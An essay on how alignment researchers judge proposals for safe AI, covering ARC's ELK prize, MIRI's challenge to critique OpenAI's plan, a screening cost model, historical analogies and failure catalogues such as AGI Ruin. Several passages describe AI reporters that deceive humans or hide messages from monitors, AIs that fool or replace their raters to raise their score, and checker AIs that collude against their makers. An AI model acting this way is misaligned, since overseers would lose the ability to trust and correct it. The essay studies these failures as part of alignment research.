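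Leike conceded that people will eventually find it very difficult to tell good AI-written proposals from ones that only look good. He thought unaided people probably can't reject every bad proposal, though he wasn't certain they would fail with proposals from the first AIs able to do useful alignment research. His plan, which later drew long critiques from other researchers, relies on the weaker claim that people with AI assistants will be better at judging proposals than at producing them. He was less sure that evaluation is always easier in philosophy. He could easily imagine an AI writing a charismatic manifesto that is very hard to refute, whereas false claims about mathematics or data are easier to catch.

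### Which research is easy to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith built on that difference in a 2025 essay about automating alignment research. He sorts research by how people can check it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a model's score on a test of honesty, and a reader can see whether the number went up. Most work in biology or physics has no single score, but researchers gradually settle disagreements through experiments and mathematics. Carlsmith calls the rest conceptual research, which people can check only by thinking and arguing about it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates, all known for persistent disagreement.

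Alignment research includes all of these. Carlsmith expects people to judge experimental work on alignment about as reliably as they judge other science, where he thinks the record is fairly good. He worries more about methods that nobody can yet test, such as Christiano's capability amplification as it stood in 2018. Naive proposals mostly fall into this group too, since they tend to be arguments without experiments. This supports part of the claim that flawed proposals are easier to make than to refute, because the best evidence for Leike's principle comes from fields with experiments or proofs, and an untested alignment plan usually has neither.

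A plan that can be judged only by argument can later become testable. Researchers can now run experiments on questions about deceptive AIs that were purely theoretical a few years ago. Carlsmith hopes that AIs will first do a large amount of experimental work, including testing better ways to evaluate research, and that people can then apply those methods to conceptual questions.

One reader thought Carlsmith had drawn the line in the wrong place, citing an example from neuroscience. Two sources gave different times for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain signalling chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating both experiments would produce the same two numbers. The reader believed that one experiment had measured something else, and that noticing this took conceptual thought. Carlsmith agreed that it did, but pointed out that once somebody has suggested the explanation,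 an experiment can test it.

The same reader pointed out that a researcher can usually check an AI reviewer's claim that a paper is missing a specific key idea, but can't verify that nothing is missing if the reviewer answers "nope, looks good". Likewise, other people can inspect a specific flaw that a human reviewer finds, but they have to take his word that he looked everywhere. A flawed plan should therefore often take less time to judge than a sound one, because the judge can stop at the first fatal flaw.

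That helps mainly with the worst proposals. A critic of another plan to automate alignment suspected that people who find papers easy to judge are remembering bad papers they rightly dismissed. Someone choosing a research direction also has to tell good papers from adequate ones, which is harder. Judging is likely to be quickest for naive proposals, whose flaws specialists already know.

### What happened when organisers paid for proposals

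Contests partly test this, because the organisers have to judge every entry. The AI Alignment Prize, which ran from 2017 to 2019 to encourage better work on alignment, received 40, 37, 12 and 10 entries in its four rounds and awarded money to 6, 5, 2 and 4 people. The organisers named the prize's lack of prestige and the demands on their own time as obstacles. Their time was evidently a problem even with no more than 40 entries per round, but reading and refuting entries may have been only part of the burden, since running a contest also involves publicity, payments and explaining decisions.

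The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, later held a contest for ways of "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), or getting an AI to answer plain questions honestly when it knows the answer and people may not. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022) offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a promising training method.

In ARC's running example, a camera watches a diamond, and an AI called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A thief could take the diamond and put a screen with a picture of it in front of the camera. The predictor may represent the theft internally, but a person watching the video sees nothing wrong. Engineers therefore train a second AI, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

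Two different reporters could do well in training. An honest one translates the information inside the predictor into answers. The other, which ARC calls a human simulator, answers with its prediction of what a person watching the video would believe. Engineers can only grade answers they can check, and on those the two reporters give the same answers. After a theft that the video doesn't reveal, the human simulator will report that the diamond is safe.

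#### The rules

ARC treated the problem as a game in which an entrant proposed a training method and ARC tried to break it with a counterexample. A counterexample was a concrete scenario in which the trained reporter would give a wrong answer. ARC published a list of nine troublesome features that such a scenario might have. For instance, the predictor's model of the world might be far larger than any human's, or tampering might leave no trace a person could ever detect. A method could earn the minimum prize without solving ELK, as long as it survived every counterexample already listed, so that ARC needed a new one to break it.

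If several people sent in similar ideas, ARC could publish the idea with a counterexample and add that counterexample to the list every later entry had to address. It had already done this with four earlier proposals, for which it paid $11,000 in total.

This rule can reduce the time it takes to refute entries. A judge who writes a separate refutation for each of N entries, at r hours each, spends N × r hours. If the entries fail in only K different ways, the judge can write K refutations and check each entry against them in a shorter time, c, for a total of K × r + N × c hours. ARC received 197 entries. With invented figures of nine hours per refutation, one hour per check and ten kinds of failure, the total would fall from 1,773 hours to 287. The saving will be large whenever many entries share a few flaws.

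ARC's other guidance also reduced the work of judging each entry. It asked entrants to describe a method precisely enough to leave no doubt about what they meant, or to supply their own counterexample to a broad idea. People could send a rough outline first, and ARC promised to try to reply with a brief verdict, which might be that it could not easily understand the proposal. That reply takes a minute to write, and the proposer then has to clarify the idea.

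#### One proposal and its counterexample

Some entrants wanted to penalise a reporter when its answer changes a lot after a small change in the predictor's internal state. ARC illustrates the idea with a thief who puts up the screen in one second, then half a second on the next attempt, then a quarter, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video, so a viewer sees nothing. An honest reporter gives the same answer for the ninth and tenth attempts, because the diamond is gone in both. The human simulator's answer changes from gone to safe, although almost nothing in the world has changed, so the penalty should apply to it.

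The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as something like a set of sentences. Inserting the word "not" hardly changes a sentence but reverses its meaning. The honest reporter's answers will therefore change abruptly after tiny changes in the predictor's state, and it will incur the penalty. The human simulator's answers may well change more smoothly, which would give it a smaller penalty.

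An entrant could patch the method by forcing the predictor to store its knowledge in a smoother form, for example one in which the modelled world changes continuously over time. ARC answers that the world itself can be abrupt. A slight difference in a ball's momentum can put it in a very different place a few seconds later, for example if it just clears a ledge instead of hitting it. ARC had seen no definition of smoothness that avoided such problems. The refutation takes a few paragraphs, but a reader has to understand ELK to follow it.

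Prizes also depended on the list of counterexamples. One group of entries suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, since an honest reporter distinguishes between situations that look identical on video. A dishonest reporter can beat this by using the predictor's state as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video. Because that counterexample was already on the list, the best of these entries received only an honourable mention.

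Another group of entries proposed rewarding the reporter when a second AI could make good use of its answers. In the simplest version, the reporter can pass hidden information to the second AI through its choice of words, while still misleading people about the diamond. ARC considered this loophole almost always available, and gave these entries honourable mentions too. Some entrants had closed it in advance, for instance by allowing only a few possible answers and requiring them to be consistent. To break those entries, ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its message in claims about things the video doesn't settle, such as events on the dark side of the Moon. This was a substantial new assumption, so those entries won prizes. The same patches would have prolonged the argument if the entrants had offered them only after ARC objected.

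#### The opposite complaint

Proposers sometimes complain that objections are easier to make than to answer, as they were under ARC's rules. An entrant's method had to work in every world with the listed features, whereas ARC had to describe just one world where it failed. ARC didn't have to show that this world was likely, and acknowledged that such situations may never come up in practice. Outside a contest, a critic may not even describe a world where the proposal fails. One commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment* complained that Yudkowsky had consistently expressed confidence that any AI clever enough to help with alignment would inevitably be trying to kill people, but had never really explained this view. Proposers then have to guess what they are answering, as they did with his "pretty huge ask" of 2018. Their complaint is fair against a critic who presents a possible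 failure as a certain one, but it is weaker against ARC, which announced its standard beforehand and let entrants argue that some of the listed features were impossible or inconsistent with each other.

### Entries, prizes and hours

ARC reports that it received 197 proposals for the ELK contest and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. The AI Alignment Awards, a 2023 contest on two set problems, including how to make an AI accept being shut down, drew 118 entries and awarded 12 prizes.

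| Contest | Entries | Main prizes | Prizes per 100 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Alignment Prize, 2017–2019 (four rounds) | 99 | 17 | 17 |
| ELK, 2022 | 197 | 32 | 16 |
| AI Alignment Awards, 2023 | 118 | 12 | 10 |

We can't infer much from the last column about how many proposals are good in general, because each contest set its own bar. ARC awarded prizes to ideas it could still break, and warned that not winning a prize didn't consistently mean a proposal had no value. The number of entries is more useful. The three contests together attracted 414 in about six years, far below the 1,000 a year in the invented example of an overwhelmed field.

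Even so, the ELK judges were short of time. According to ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners*, they had evaluated 30 distinct proposals from 25 people, submitted before 14 January 2022. If the final total of 197 includes those 30, the other 167 arrived in the last month. ARC later admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgement calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. It expected that it had made plenty of mistakes, and said it lacked the time to correct them.

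ARC was pleasantly surprised by the number and quality of the submissions, but they were more similar than it had expected. It grouped about 90% of them by the counterexamples that broke them, and it had already considered most of the approaches. This fits Wentworth's guess that newcomers tend to start with the same few ideas, but the submissions may also have been similar because ARC had asked all the entrants to start from the same technical report, which discussed several approaches and hinted at which were promising.

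People have said less about their hours than about the money. A member of LessWrong's staff said they hadn't entered the AI Alignment Prize because they did not expect to win without about a month of work. One participant developed his idea in his spare time, alongside coursework and research on designing molecules. If a judge spent nine hours on an entry that took a month of full-time work, or roughly 160 hours, writing it would have taken about 18 times as long as judging it, which is the reverse of the idea that proposals take less work to make than to judge.

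A writer on LessWrong later guessed that hundreds of hours had gone into the effort to attract solutions to ELK. If the total was 500 hours, that is about two and a half hours per entry. This is believable for the judges but surely too low for the entrants, who had to understand ARC's report before they could write anything. These guesses are too rough to establish a ratio, but they don't suggest that serious entries took longer to judge than to write.

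Contest entrants are also an unusual group. Someone who spends weeks on an entry has already accepted that the problem is hard, and probably has some of the background that a critic would otherwise need to teach. Someone who writes a plan in an hour is less likely to read nine conditions for a valid entry and work through them, so contests may screen out the proposals that take less effort to make than to refute.

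ELK was also far better specified than alignment as a whole. Everyone agreed on what the reporter was supposed to do and what would count as a failure, whereas an unsolicited plan for safe AI often specifies neither. ARC could end any argument by declining to award a prize, so it had to convince itself that an entry failed but didn't have to convince the entrant.

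## When do senior researchers decline to answer, and what does it cost?

Outside a contest, researchers aren't obliged to evaluate the plans for safe AI that people send them. Some don't reply. Others hold back a critique so that someone else will write it, or expect authors to find flaws in existing schemes before offering new ones. These practices save experts time, but the harm from not answering depends on how many of the plans are good and on who would have learned from an answer.

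### Holding back a critique

In August 2022 OpenAI published its plan for alignment, which was to train models on human feedback, train other models to help people evaluate them, and then follow Leike's strategy of having AI do alignment research. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, disagreed with the approach but wanted to praise OpenAI for having a plan and publishing it. That December they asked readers to criticise the plan before they published their own criticism.

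Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote up the request in *A challenge for AGI organizations, and a challenge for readers* (2022), asking readers to write down their own thoughts on the plan first and try to make a critique by Yudkowsky and Soares unnecessary. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can.) Yudkowsky asked readers to flag any point they had heard from someone at MIRI. Soares called the exercise a chance for them to show that they would have seen the problems themselves.

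The stated aim was redundancy. If only two people can spot a fatal flaw, it goes unnoticed whenever both are busy or mistaken. The same reasoning applies at least as well to amateur plans, which more people are able to criticise than OpenAI's.

One reader spent about two hours writing thirteen numbered points, leaving one blank as a warning against treating any such list as complete. The main complaint was that OpenAI had no way of noticing if its assumptions turned out false, and no procedure for changing course if they did. The reader sorted the points by origin. Three seemed original, three came almost directly from MIRI, and the reader was unsure about the other seven. The reader guessed that two or three of those seven might still have turned up if MIRI had disappeared six years earlier. On that estimate, the reader would have produced five or six of the thirteen without MIRI, but that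 may be too high, since people easily forget where they picked up an idea.

Another reader took about three hours to write a critique, including the reading, and was surprised at how hard it was. The critique predicted that human feedback would teach models to produce answers that look good, and that these models would pass the fault on when they helped to train their successors. The reader thought the critique was probably quite bad and not worth most people's time.

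The longest effort, *My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* (2022), took about a week. It was the author's first attempt to assess an alignment plan, and three people gave feedback on it. It lists six steps that must all succeed. OpenAI had adequately addressed the first, building an AI assistant, but had said nothing about three others: deciding when it is safe to move to a more powerful assistant, using AI to end the period of greatest danger, and working out what sort of future people want. Such a list is more useful to a proposer than a prediction of doom because it shows what the plan would have to add.

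Wentworth needed far less time because he had already written down his objections. He posted links to three of his essays, which he said covered the most serious problems. Answering one plan therefore took anywhere from a few minutes, in Wentworth's case, to a week.

Leike thanked everyone who had taken part and said he would be very excited to see more critiques. On 5 December he published *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. He didn't expect it to persuade most of the forum's readers, but he hoped it would give them "additional surface area to critique". The argument continued in a thread called *Why I'm optimistic about OpenAI's alignment approach* (2022), where one critic objected that an AI's actions are easier to judge than its motives, and that an AI with bad motives might manipulate its judges. Leike agreed that motives matter. He thought a lot depended on whether they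 came from the reward model or from something opaque inside the AI. The reward model is the component that scores answers during training, and engineers can test it extensively.

The challenge succeeded in inviting criticism, but it was incomplete as a lesson because readers who spend three hours on an exercise want to know which answers were right. An expert who holds back a critique teaches people most by eventually publishing it, so that they can compare it with their own.

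The challenge also gave experts more to correct. *OpenAI's Alignment Plan is not S.M.A.R.T.* (2023), another response, applies a management checklist under which goals should be specific, measurable, achievable, relevant and time-bound. Its author also suggested that OpenAI's alignment work might be a fig leaf, arguing that the goal of alignment is that AI does not kill everyone and that OpenAI used the word for much else. Christiano, one of the field's best-known researchers, replied with a long history of the word to show that it had never had such a narrow meaning. The critic then patched the argument, claiming only that some of what OpenAI calls alignment is really capability. The challenge therefore saved Yudkowsky's time partly by using Christiano's.

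### Asking newcomers to break something first

Experts can also use the advice in Arbital's entry *Show me what you've broken* as a screen, putting off reading a newcomer's plan until the newcomer has found a real flaw in someone else's. A specific flaw is usually quick to check. The advice reflects Yudkowsky's argument in *AI safety mindset* that a very capable AI may find ways to pursue its goal that nobody foresaw, much as an attacker finds the hole in a security system. Someone who has never looked for such holes in other people's designs probably hasn't looked hard for them in their own.

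But this rule tests the author, and someone who is poor at attacking other people's plans can still produce a good one. The commenter who doubted the parallel with ciphers also rejected the rule for most of modern cryptography, and thought it "at best debatable" for alignment. The entry's defender pointed out that in computer security, breaking a widely used system brings great prestige.

Alignment offers less of that reward. Few of the proposed schemes are in use, and a critic usually can't demonstrate an attack on one. So a newcomer who breaks a scheme has only an argument, which the scheme's author may reject. The December challenge partly made up for this by supplying a prominent target and an audience.

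MIRI rationed its attention more loosely. When asked about MIRI's plan, Bensinger said it had none for solving alignment and was looking for hopeful ideas from anyone. MIRI tried to make sure that any unfunded idea with even "a tiny scrap of hope" got funding, and it would put everything it had into an idea with a significant amount of hope. Several ideas had met the first standard, but none had met the second. An idea that met neither would get no money and, presumably, no detailed reply.

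### For and against

The best argument for declining is that answering every proposal leads to more proposals and worse ones. If an expert will find the flaw, the author has little reason to spend a day looking for it, and may respond to each answer with a patched version. When the expert declines, the search for flaws is left to the author, who knows the plan best and has the most time for it.

Serious researchers may also lose very little when senior researchers don't answer. In one forum exchange, somebody complained that people keep bringing Yudkowsky new schemes to shoot down. A researcher disputed this, and described trying to break their own proposals, disagreeing with Yudkowsky about what was wrong with them, and usually not asking him because his answer was unlikely to help. If that is typical, the people most likely to have a good plan aren't waiting for his answer.

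Newcomers lose more when nobody replies, because they can't tell whether their plan had an obvious flaw, was too vague to follow, or was never read. The forum author who proposed a rule for a well-behaved AI learned exactly where it failed from a few lines of criticism. Without them, he might have kept working on it or concluded that nobody could refute it.

Onlookers can also misread silence. A funder can't tell whether specialists ignored a plan because it was hopeless or because it stumped them. A harsh verdict without reasons can mislead people the other way, into dismissing their own ideas. One reader complained that most people learned from Yudkowsky to keep quiet even if they thought they had a solution, because they weren't him.

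When senior researchers don't answer, other readers may not either. After Bensinger posted the challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter wrote that serious reviews of difficult work take more time and dedication than anyone can expect from a forum. The commenter thought that established researchers who wanted more open discussion should look for flawed but promising work by little-known people and point out what was valuable in it. Bensinger liked the idea. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if more than half of the forum's regular commenters could get substantive replies from staff at the leading AI companies by sending a few e-mails. If this guess is right, some authors got no answer because they never asked for one.

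### What a ten-minute look saves

An expert can also screen, giving every proposal a quick first look and only some a full reading. In an invented example, 200 proposals arrive, four of them are good, and a full reading takes two hours and always gives the right verdict. Reading all 200 in full would take 400 hours.

Now suppose a ten-minute look lets through 80% of the good proposals and 10% of the bad ones. Looking at all 200 takes about 33 hours. On average, 3.2 good proposals and 19.6 bad ones get through, and reading those takes about 46 more hours. The total is about 79 hours, and the expert misses an average of 0.8 good proposals.

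| What the expert does | Hours | Good proposals found, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reads nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Reads about 40 proposals picked at random | 79 | 0.8 |
| Screens all 200, then reads what gets through | 79 | 3.2 |
| Has a colleague screen all 200 too, and reads whatever either of them lets through | 149 | 3.8 |
| Reads everything | 400 | 4 |

Screening takes about 25 hours for each good proposal found. Reading the roughly 177 rejected proposals to find the 0.8 good ones that screening missed would take another 354 hours, or about 440 hours for each good proposal. Even that would be worth doing if writing a good proposal from scratch takes 2,000 hours, as in the earlier example.

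Four good proposals in 200 is probably too high an estimate. If only one in 1,000 is good, screening takes about 460 hours for each good one it finds, and rechecking the rejects takes about 9,000. An expert should then screen proposals but not recheck the rejects. With these error rates, skipping even the ten-minute screen makes sense only when fewer than about one proposal in 4,400 is good.

Explaining the rejections can take longer than making them. The screen rejects about 177 proposals. Spending half an hour explaining each rejection would add 89 hours and more than double the total time, while spending two minutes on a one-line reason would add only six hours. So the expert can prevent most of the harm that silence does to authors in little extra time, as long as the authors don't all write back to argue.

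The 80% is the least reliable number in the example. A quick reader recognises good work partly by its resemblance to other good work, so the proposals lost are likely to be the unfamiliar ones, including any that outsiders wrote in their own vocabulary. A colleague's second look recovers most of the loss only if the two readers make different mistakes. If they trained together and share the same prejudices, they may find nothing in the extra 70 hours.

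### The Paris Academy and the circle-squarers

On 3 May 1775, the Royal Academy of Sciences in Paris voted to stop receiving or examining papers on squaring the circle, the problem of constructing, with ruler and compass, a square with exactly the same area as a given circle (Jacob, 2005, *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*). It also refused attempts to trisect the angle and designs for perpetual motion.

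The paper that provoked the vote came from la Frainaye, a valet to the Duke of Orléans. The Academy had severely criticised his first attempt in 1772, and three years later he submitted a proof that π equals 256/81, or about 3.16. The proof relied on his own definition of a square root, which made the square root of a quantity one eighth of it.

By then the Academy had received more than 300 papers on the subject since 1686, an average of fewer than four a year, although they arrived much more often after 1740. Jacob identified about 150 authors, or roughly two papers each, so the papers came from a modest number of people, some of whom wrote repeatedly.

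The Academy published four reasons for its decision. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had shown a closely related problem to be impossible. The Academy had learned from more than 70 years of experience that criticism did not dissuade the authors. The public wrongly believed that governments had promised large rewards for a solution, and a declaration would correct this. Finally, the obsession had ruined families and disturbed public order.

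Jacob finds the last reason exaggerated, since only about ten of the 150 authors behaved unreasonably. The claim about criticism has better support. Jacques Mathulon, a doctor in Lyon, was so sure of his solution that he promised nearly 3,000 gold louis to anyone who proved it false. François Nicole, a member of the Academy, demonstrated the error in a journal in 1727. His refutation didn't convince Mathulon, but it did satisfy an onlooker, the judge who made Mathulon pay.

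One group of academicians, led by the mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, wanted a ban, while another wanted to educate the circle-squarers. The Academy had already been falling silent for years. In 1741 it still wrote a report on an author who offered to prove his claims if somebody paid his expenses, but by 1758 it left similar letters out of its minutes. After the vote of 1775, everyone at least knew what to expect. A public refusal with reasons takes little more work than silence, and onlookers can't mistake it for having no answer to give.

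The Academy still received solutions. In 1785 Pierre Lanous, who had never been to school, sent one in after five years of work and asked for the prize. People the Academy had turned away often published anyway to appeal to public opinion, and one took the Academy to court.

When researchers decline to refute flawed proposals, their field can also lose the discoveries they would have made in the process. Adriaan Metius is said to have found 355/113, a value of π correct to six decimal places, while refuting a false claim to have squared the circle. Christiaan Huygens published a treatise on measuring the circle in response to another such claim. But most circle-squarers at the time were scholars, and attempts by people without mathematical training were less likely to lead to discoveries.

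Ferdinand Lindemann proved in 1882 that nobody can square the circle, so none of the papers the Academy refused after 1775 could have contained a solution. In terms of the screening example, the number of good proposals was zero, and the Academy lost nothing by refusing the papers unread.

Alignment researchers have no such assurance. Few of them think the problem is impossible, and a ban on proposed solutions would exclude a sound plan along with the flawed ones. They could refuse a narrower class of hopeless plans, such as those that maximise some simple sign of happiness. But somebody would have to read each plan, at least briefly, to see that it belonged to that class, whereas the Academy's secretary could recognise a circle-squaring from its title.

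### Heegner's proof

Mathematics also has a well-known case of specialists wrongly dismissing an outsider. In 1952, Kurt Heegner, a private scholar in Berlin who had worked in radio engineering, published a proof of a conjecture that goes back to Carl Friedrich Gauss. The conjecture concerns number systems in which every number breaks down into primes in only one way. Ordinary whole numbers follow this rule, so 6 is only 2 × 3. If the square root of −5 is added, 6 also equals (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5), and the rule fails. The conjecture implies that exactly nine systems of this kind, each built on the square root of a negative number, keep the rule.

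Specialists thought Heegner's proof had a serious gap, and for about fifteen years they gave it little credit. Alan Baker and Harold Stark independently proved the result in the mid-1960s. When Stark went back to Heegner's paper, he found the gap was small and he could fill it. Heegner had died in 1965. His paper also contained a method for finding solutions to certain equations, which Bryan Birch later developed and number theorists still use.

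Heegner's paper got past the first look, since a respected journal printed it. Expert readers then saw an apparent gap and didn't spend the extra time to find out whether it mattered. People sometimes cite the case as a reason to read everything, but it mainly shows that even a full reading can give the wrong verdict. It doesn't show how often such mistakes happen, because nobody remembers the many faulty proofs that specialists rightly ignored.

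Mathematicians discovered that they had been wrong to dismiss Heegner's proof because Baker and Stark reached the same conclusion by other routes, which gave people a reason to look at his argument again. A neglected alignment plan is unlikely to get that kind of confirmation. Another researcher may think of the same method, but two people can share a bad idea, and a full test might require building the dangerous AI. Delay also matters more in alignment. Mathematicians could wait fifteen years for a theorem, but a sound alignment plan is of no use if people rediscover it after somebody has built an AI that needed it.

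Accepting a wrong alignment plan might do damage that nobody can undo, whereas accepting a wrong proof does limited damage because someone can withdraw it later. Leike's rule that rejecting bad proposals matters more than catching good ones therefore suits the final decision to rely on a plan. A ten-minute look decides only who gets two hours of an expert's time, so an expert can be generous at that stage and still be strict in the final decision.

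## How can one catalogue answer many proposals?

The Paris Academy's vote of 1775 also covered designs for perpetual motion, and a modern physicist could have given it a better reason for refusing those. A machine that does work for ever without fuel would have to create energy, which no arrangement of wheels and weights can do. The physicist can therefore reject a design without finding the part that fails, and can use the same argument against later designs.

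Several alignment researchers have tried to write objections of this sort and have published them in catalogues, which are lists of failure modes that readers can apply to proposals the author has never seen.

### Attacking an assumption instead of a plan

A proposal consists of a method and a reason to expect the method to produce an aligned AI. Suppose one person proposes to reward an AI for making people smile, another for earning high ratings from its users, and another for following a written code of conduct. The methods differ, but all three people assume that an AI rewarded for scoring well on a measure will come to care about what the measure stands for. A critic who shows that this assumption is false has answered every proposal that relies on it, including later ones, such as a proposal to reward the AI for donating to charity.

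The next proposer then has to show either that her plan works without the assumption or that the assumption holds in her case before an expert spends time on the plan. ARC used the same idea when it made contest entrants address every counterexample already on its list. Patches also become less of a burden, because the objection still applies to any patch that keeps the assumption.

The critic has refuted only the reason for the plan, so the plan might still work for a reason its inventor never thought of. A funder will seldom care about that possibility, but a proposer may feel that nobody has answered her. Somebody also has to decide whether a plan relies on the assumption, which is hard when the plan can be read in several ways.

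### Early catalogues

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom named several general failures, including "perverse instantiation", in which an AI does what its goal literally requires but in a way its makers would hate, such as fixing people's faces into a smile. Because the failure has a name, a critic can tell the next person who proposes maximising happiness to look it up.

Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015), in *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, started from the proposals instead and sorted them into actions by society (such as regulation), external constraints on an AI (such as confinement), and designs meant to make the AI safe from within. They commented on each group in a 33-page survey with more than 300 references.

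They also set a test for every proposal, one they thought people often forgot. A plan needs some way to ensure that most AIs, or perhaps nearly all, are either safe from the start or unable to do much harm, because making some AIs safe doesn't stop other people from building dangerous ones. Any plan that ends when one careful company has finished its work fails this test, whatever the company's method.

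They also report a general warning that every moral theory proposed so far would have bad results if a superintelligent machine were programmed to carry it out. A machine that maximised the satisfaction of people's preferences, for example, might alter their brains so that they wanted only what was easy to provide. This resembles the flaw Hibbard conceded in 2012.

Besides rejecting some proposals, Sotala and Yampolskiy identified several approaches as promising, including regulation and confinement in the medium term and machines that learn human values in the long term. They admit in a footnote that they had no time to take proper account of Bostrom's book, so their survey already needed updating when it appeared.

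Arbital's writers made a separate page for each failure mode, including one on patch resistance and another on what an AI does when engineers block its preferred plan. A critic can link to the one page a proposer needs, and the proposer can follow its links to any background she lacks.

### Why Yudkowsky wrote a list

Yudkowsky tried several times to write a well-organised account of why AGI would kill everyone. He explains at the start of *AGI Ruin* that people have different reasons for hope and want to hear different points first, and that some were loudly upset when he began elsewhere. In 2022 he gave up and published what he called a "poorly organized list of individual rants", because the alternative was publishing nothing.

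The original has 43 numbered entries, though MIRI's web version stops numbering at 36. The first 36 fall into groups: why somebody has to solve the problem soon and on the first try, why good behaviour in training may not last, why engineers can't install a chosen goal, why looking inside the AI won't be enough, and a few schemes that Yudkowsky considers unworkable. Entries 37 to 43 mostly concern the people working on the problem.

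His standard for proposals is modest. He would accept a powerful AI with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, and he doesn't ask for a proof of safety or an AI that shares human values exactly. He also thinks the problem can be solved. He guesses that researchers with a textbook from a hundred years in the future could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months. He denies only that they will discover what the textbook contains in time, without a second attempt. So a critic can't cite an entry as proof that alignment is impossible, and a proposer can't dismiss the entry for failing to prove that.

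Yudkowsky's list also assumes that readers already understand orthogonality (the idea that a very intelligent system can have almost any goal) and instrumental convergence. He tells everyone else to find a different introduction, but MIRI's version of the list includes a short introduction.

### What the entries rule out

Entries 5 to 7 are about plans to use AI only for something harmless. Yudkowsky remarks that a sponge is very safe, but building one doesn't stop another laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He calls a drastic act that would stop it a "pivotal act". His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips on which companies train AI. He doesn't recommend this, and says it would take slightly more power than is needed. An AI capable of a pivotal act would be dangerous, so a harmless one would leave the other laboratories free to carry on.

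Yudkowsky argues in entry 7 that no task is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else. If a task that strong needed only human ability, people could do it now, but they can't, because others would oppose them with equal ability. The AI would have to work out things that people cannot, and he doesn't believe that weakness alone could make such an AI safe. The argument assumes that a pivotal act is needed. Christiano rejects that assumption, so anyone who agrees with him can skip these three entries.

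Entry 10 concerns distribution shift. Engineers have to train an AI where its mistakes are survivable and hope that its good behaviour carries over to situations where they aren't, because they can't let it kill people, mark the result as bad and train it again. The researchers in the tank story could have gone back and photographed tanks in sunshine, but alignment researchers can't collect the missing examples without causing the disaster they want to prevent. Yudkowsky thinks this point alone defeats many naive proposals, whose proponents never describe what training they would do or which of the AI's outputs they would score.

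Yudkowsky argues in entry 16 that training an AI on a goal doesn't give it that goal, so choosing a better goal doesn't help. Natural selection favoured whatever left more copies of an organism's genes, which is an exact and simple target, but the people it produced don't pursue that target, as their use of contraception shows. He thinks this argument is enough to refute "entire categories" of proposals that depend on the AI adopting the goal it is trained on. He also has theoretical reasons, but by his own account evolution is the only known case, so the entry is only as strong as the comparison between evolution and the training of a neural network.

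Entry 18 covers the case where that comparison is wrong and the AI does learn to care about its score. People or instruments produce the score, and an AI can raise it by doing what people want or by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them. ARC's thief, who puts a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, is a small example of such deception. An AI that wants a high score above all has a reason to take control of whatever produces it.

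A patch that fixes the problem in entry 16 tends to raise the one in entry 18, and vice versa. If training fails to make the AI care about the score, nobody knows what it cares about (entry 16), and if training succeeds, the AI has a motive to seize the score (entry 18). To avoid both problems, a proposer would have to explain how training could give an AI a goal that concerns the world itself, such as keeping the diamond safe, and Yudkowsky says in entry 19 that nobody knows how.

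Entry 35 deals with plans to set AIs against each other. In Yudkowsky's example, one AI designs tiny machines and has a hidden goal of filling the universe with staples, while the AI that checks its designs has the same goal for paperclips. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its work. If the checker can read the designer's code well enough to verify the commitment, both do better by cooperating than by serving their makers. In a simpler version, the designer hides instructions for a new superintelligence that will divide everything between the two AIs. Yudkowsky says AIs of human-level ability could not verify such commitments, so the main argument does not apply to a plan that uses only those AIs as watchdogs.

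| Entry | Assumption under attack | What a proposer would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | An AI too weak to be dangerous can still prevent disaster | A safe task that stops others from building a lethal AI, or a reason why nobody needs one |
| 10 | Good behaviour in safe training carries over to dangerous situations | Why it carries over, for a specific method of training |
| 16 | Training an AI on a goal gives it that goal | What goal the AI ends up with, and how engineers can tell |
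| 18 | A high score means that people got what they wanted | A score that the AI can't raise by fooling or replacing people |
| 35 | AIs with different goals keep each other honest | Why the AIs can't strike a bargain |

### Training on human approval, entry by entry

The entries are easier to judge when applied to an actual plan. AI companies commonly have people give a model's answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, then train the model to produce answers people like. According to *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, this works pretty well for current models. Suppose someone proposes to make a superintelligent AI safe the same way.

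Entries 5 to 7 raise the question of what the AI is for. If it only answers letters, the plan may work but doesn't protect anyone from other people's AIs. The proposer says the AI will design defences against them, which requires a far more capable machine. Entry 10 now applies, because the raters have seen only designs that were safe to try. They could mark down a bad letter after reading it, but a lethal defence system would kill them before they could rate it.

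The proposer answers that the AI will have learned to want human approval and will keep wanting it. According to entry 16, the AI may have learned to want something else that happened to earn approval during training, such as sounding confident. According to entry 18, even an AI that does want approval can get more of it by misleading the raters or taking over the system that records their ratings.

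She might then patch the plan by choosing wiser raters, which entry 20 covers. People make predictable mistakes, and an AI that learns to predict their ratings exactly will also learn to predict those mistakes. It will predict its highest scores where the raters are wrong. Wiser raters make fewer mistakes, but an AI that searches hard for high scores will look for the ones that remain. If she gives the raters a second AI to help them spot problems, entry 35 applies, and so does entry 16 again, since somebody has to train the helper.

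*The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, presents much of this case through the example of a tiger. Training a tiger not to eat people teaches it to connect certain actions with the whip, but doesn't make it care about human life. The training may fail if the tiger gets hungry enough. A slightly cleverer tiger wouldn't need to be hungry, because it would realise that the threat of the whip ends when its trainer dies.

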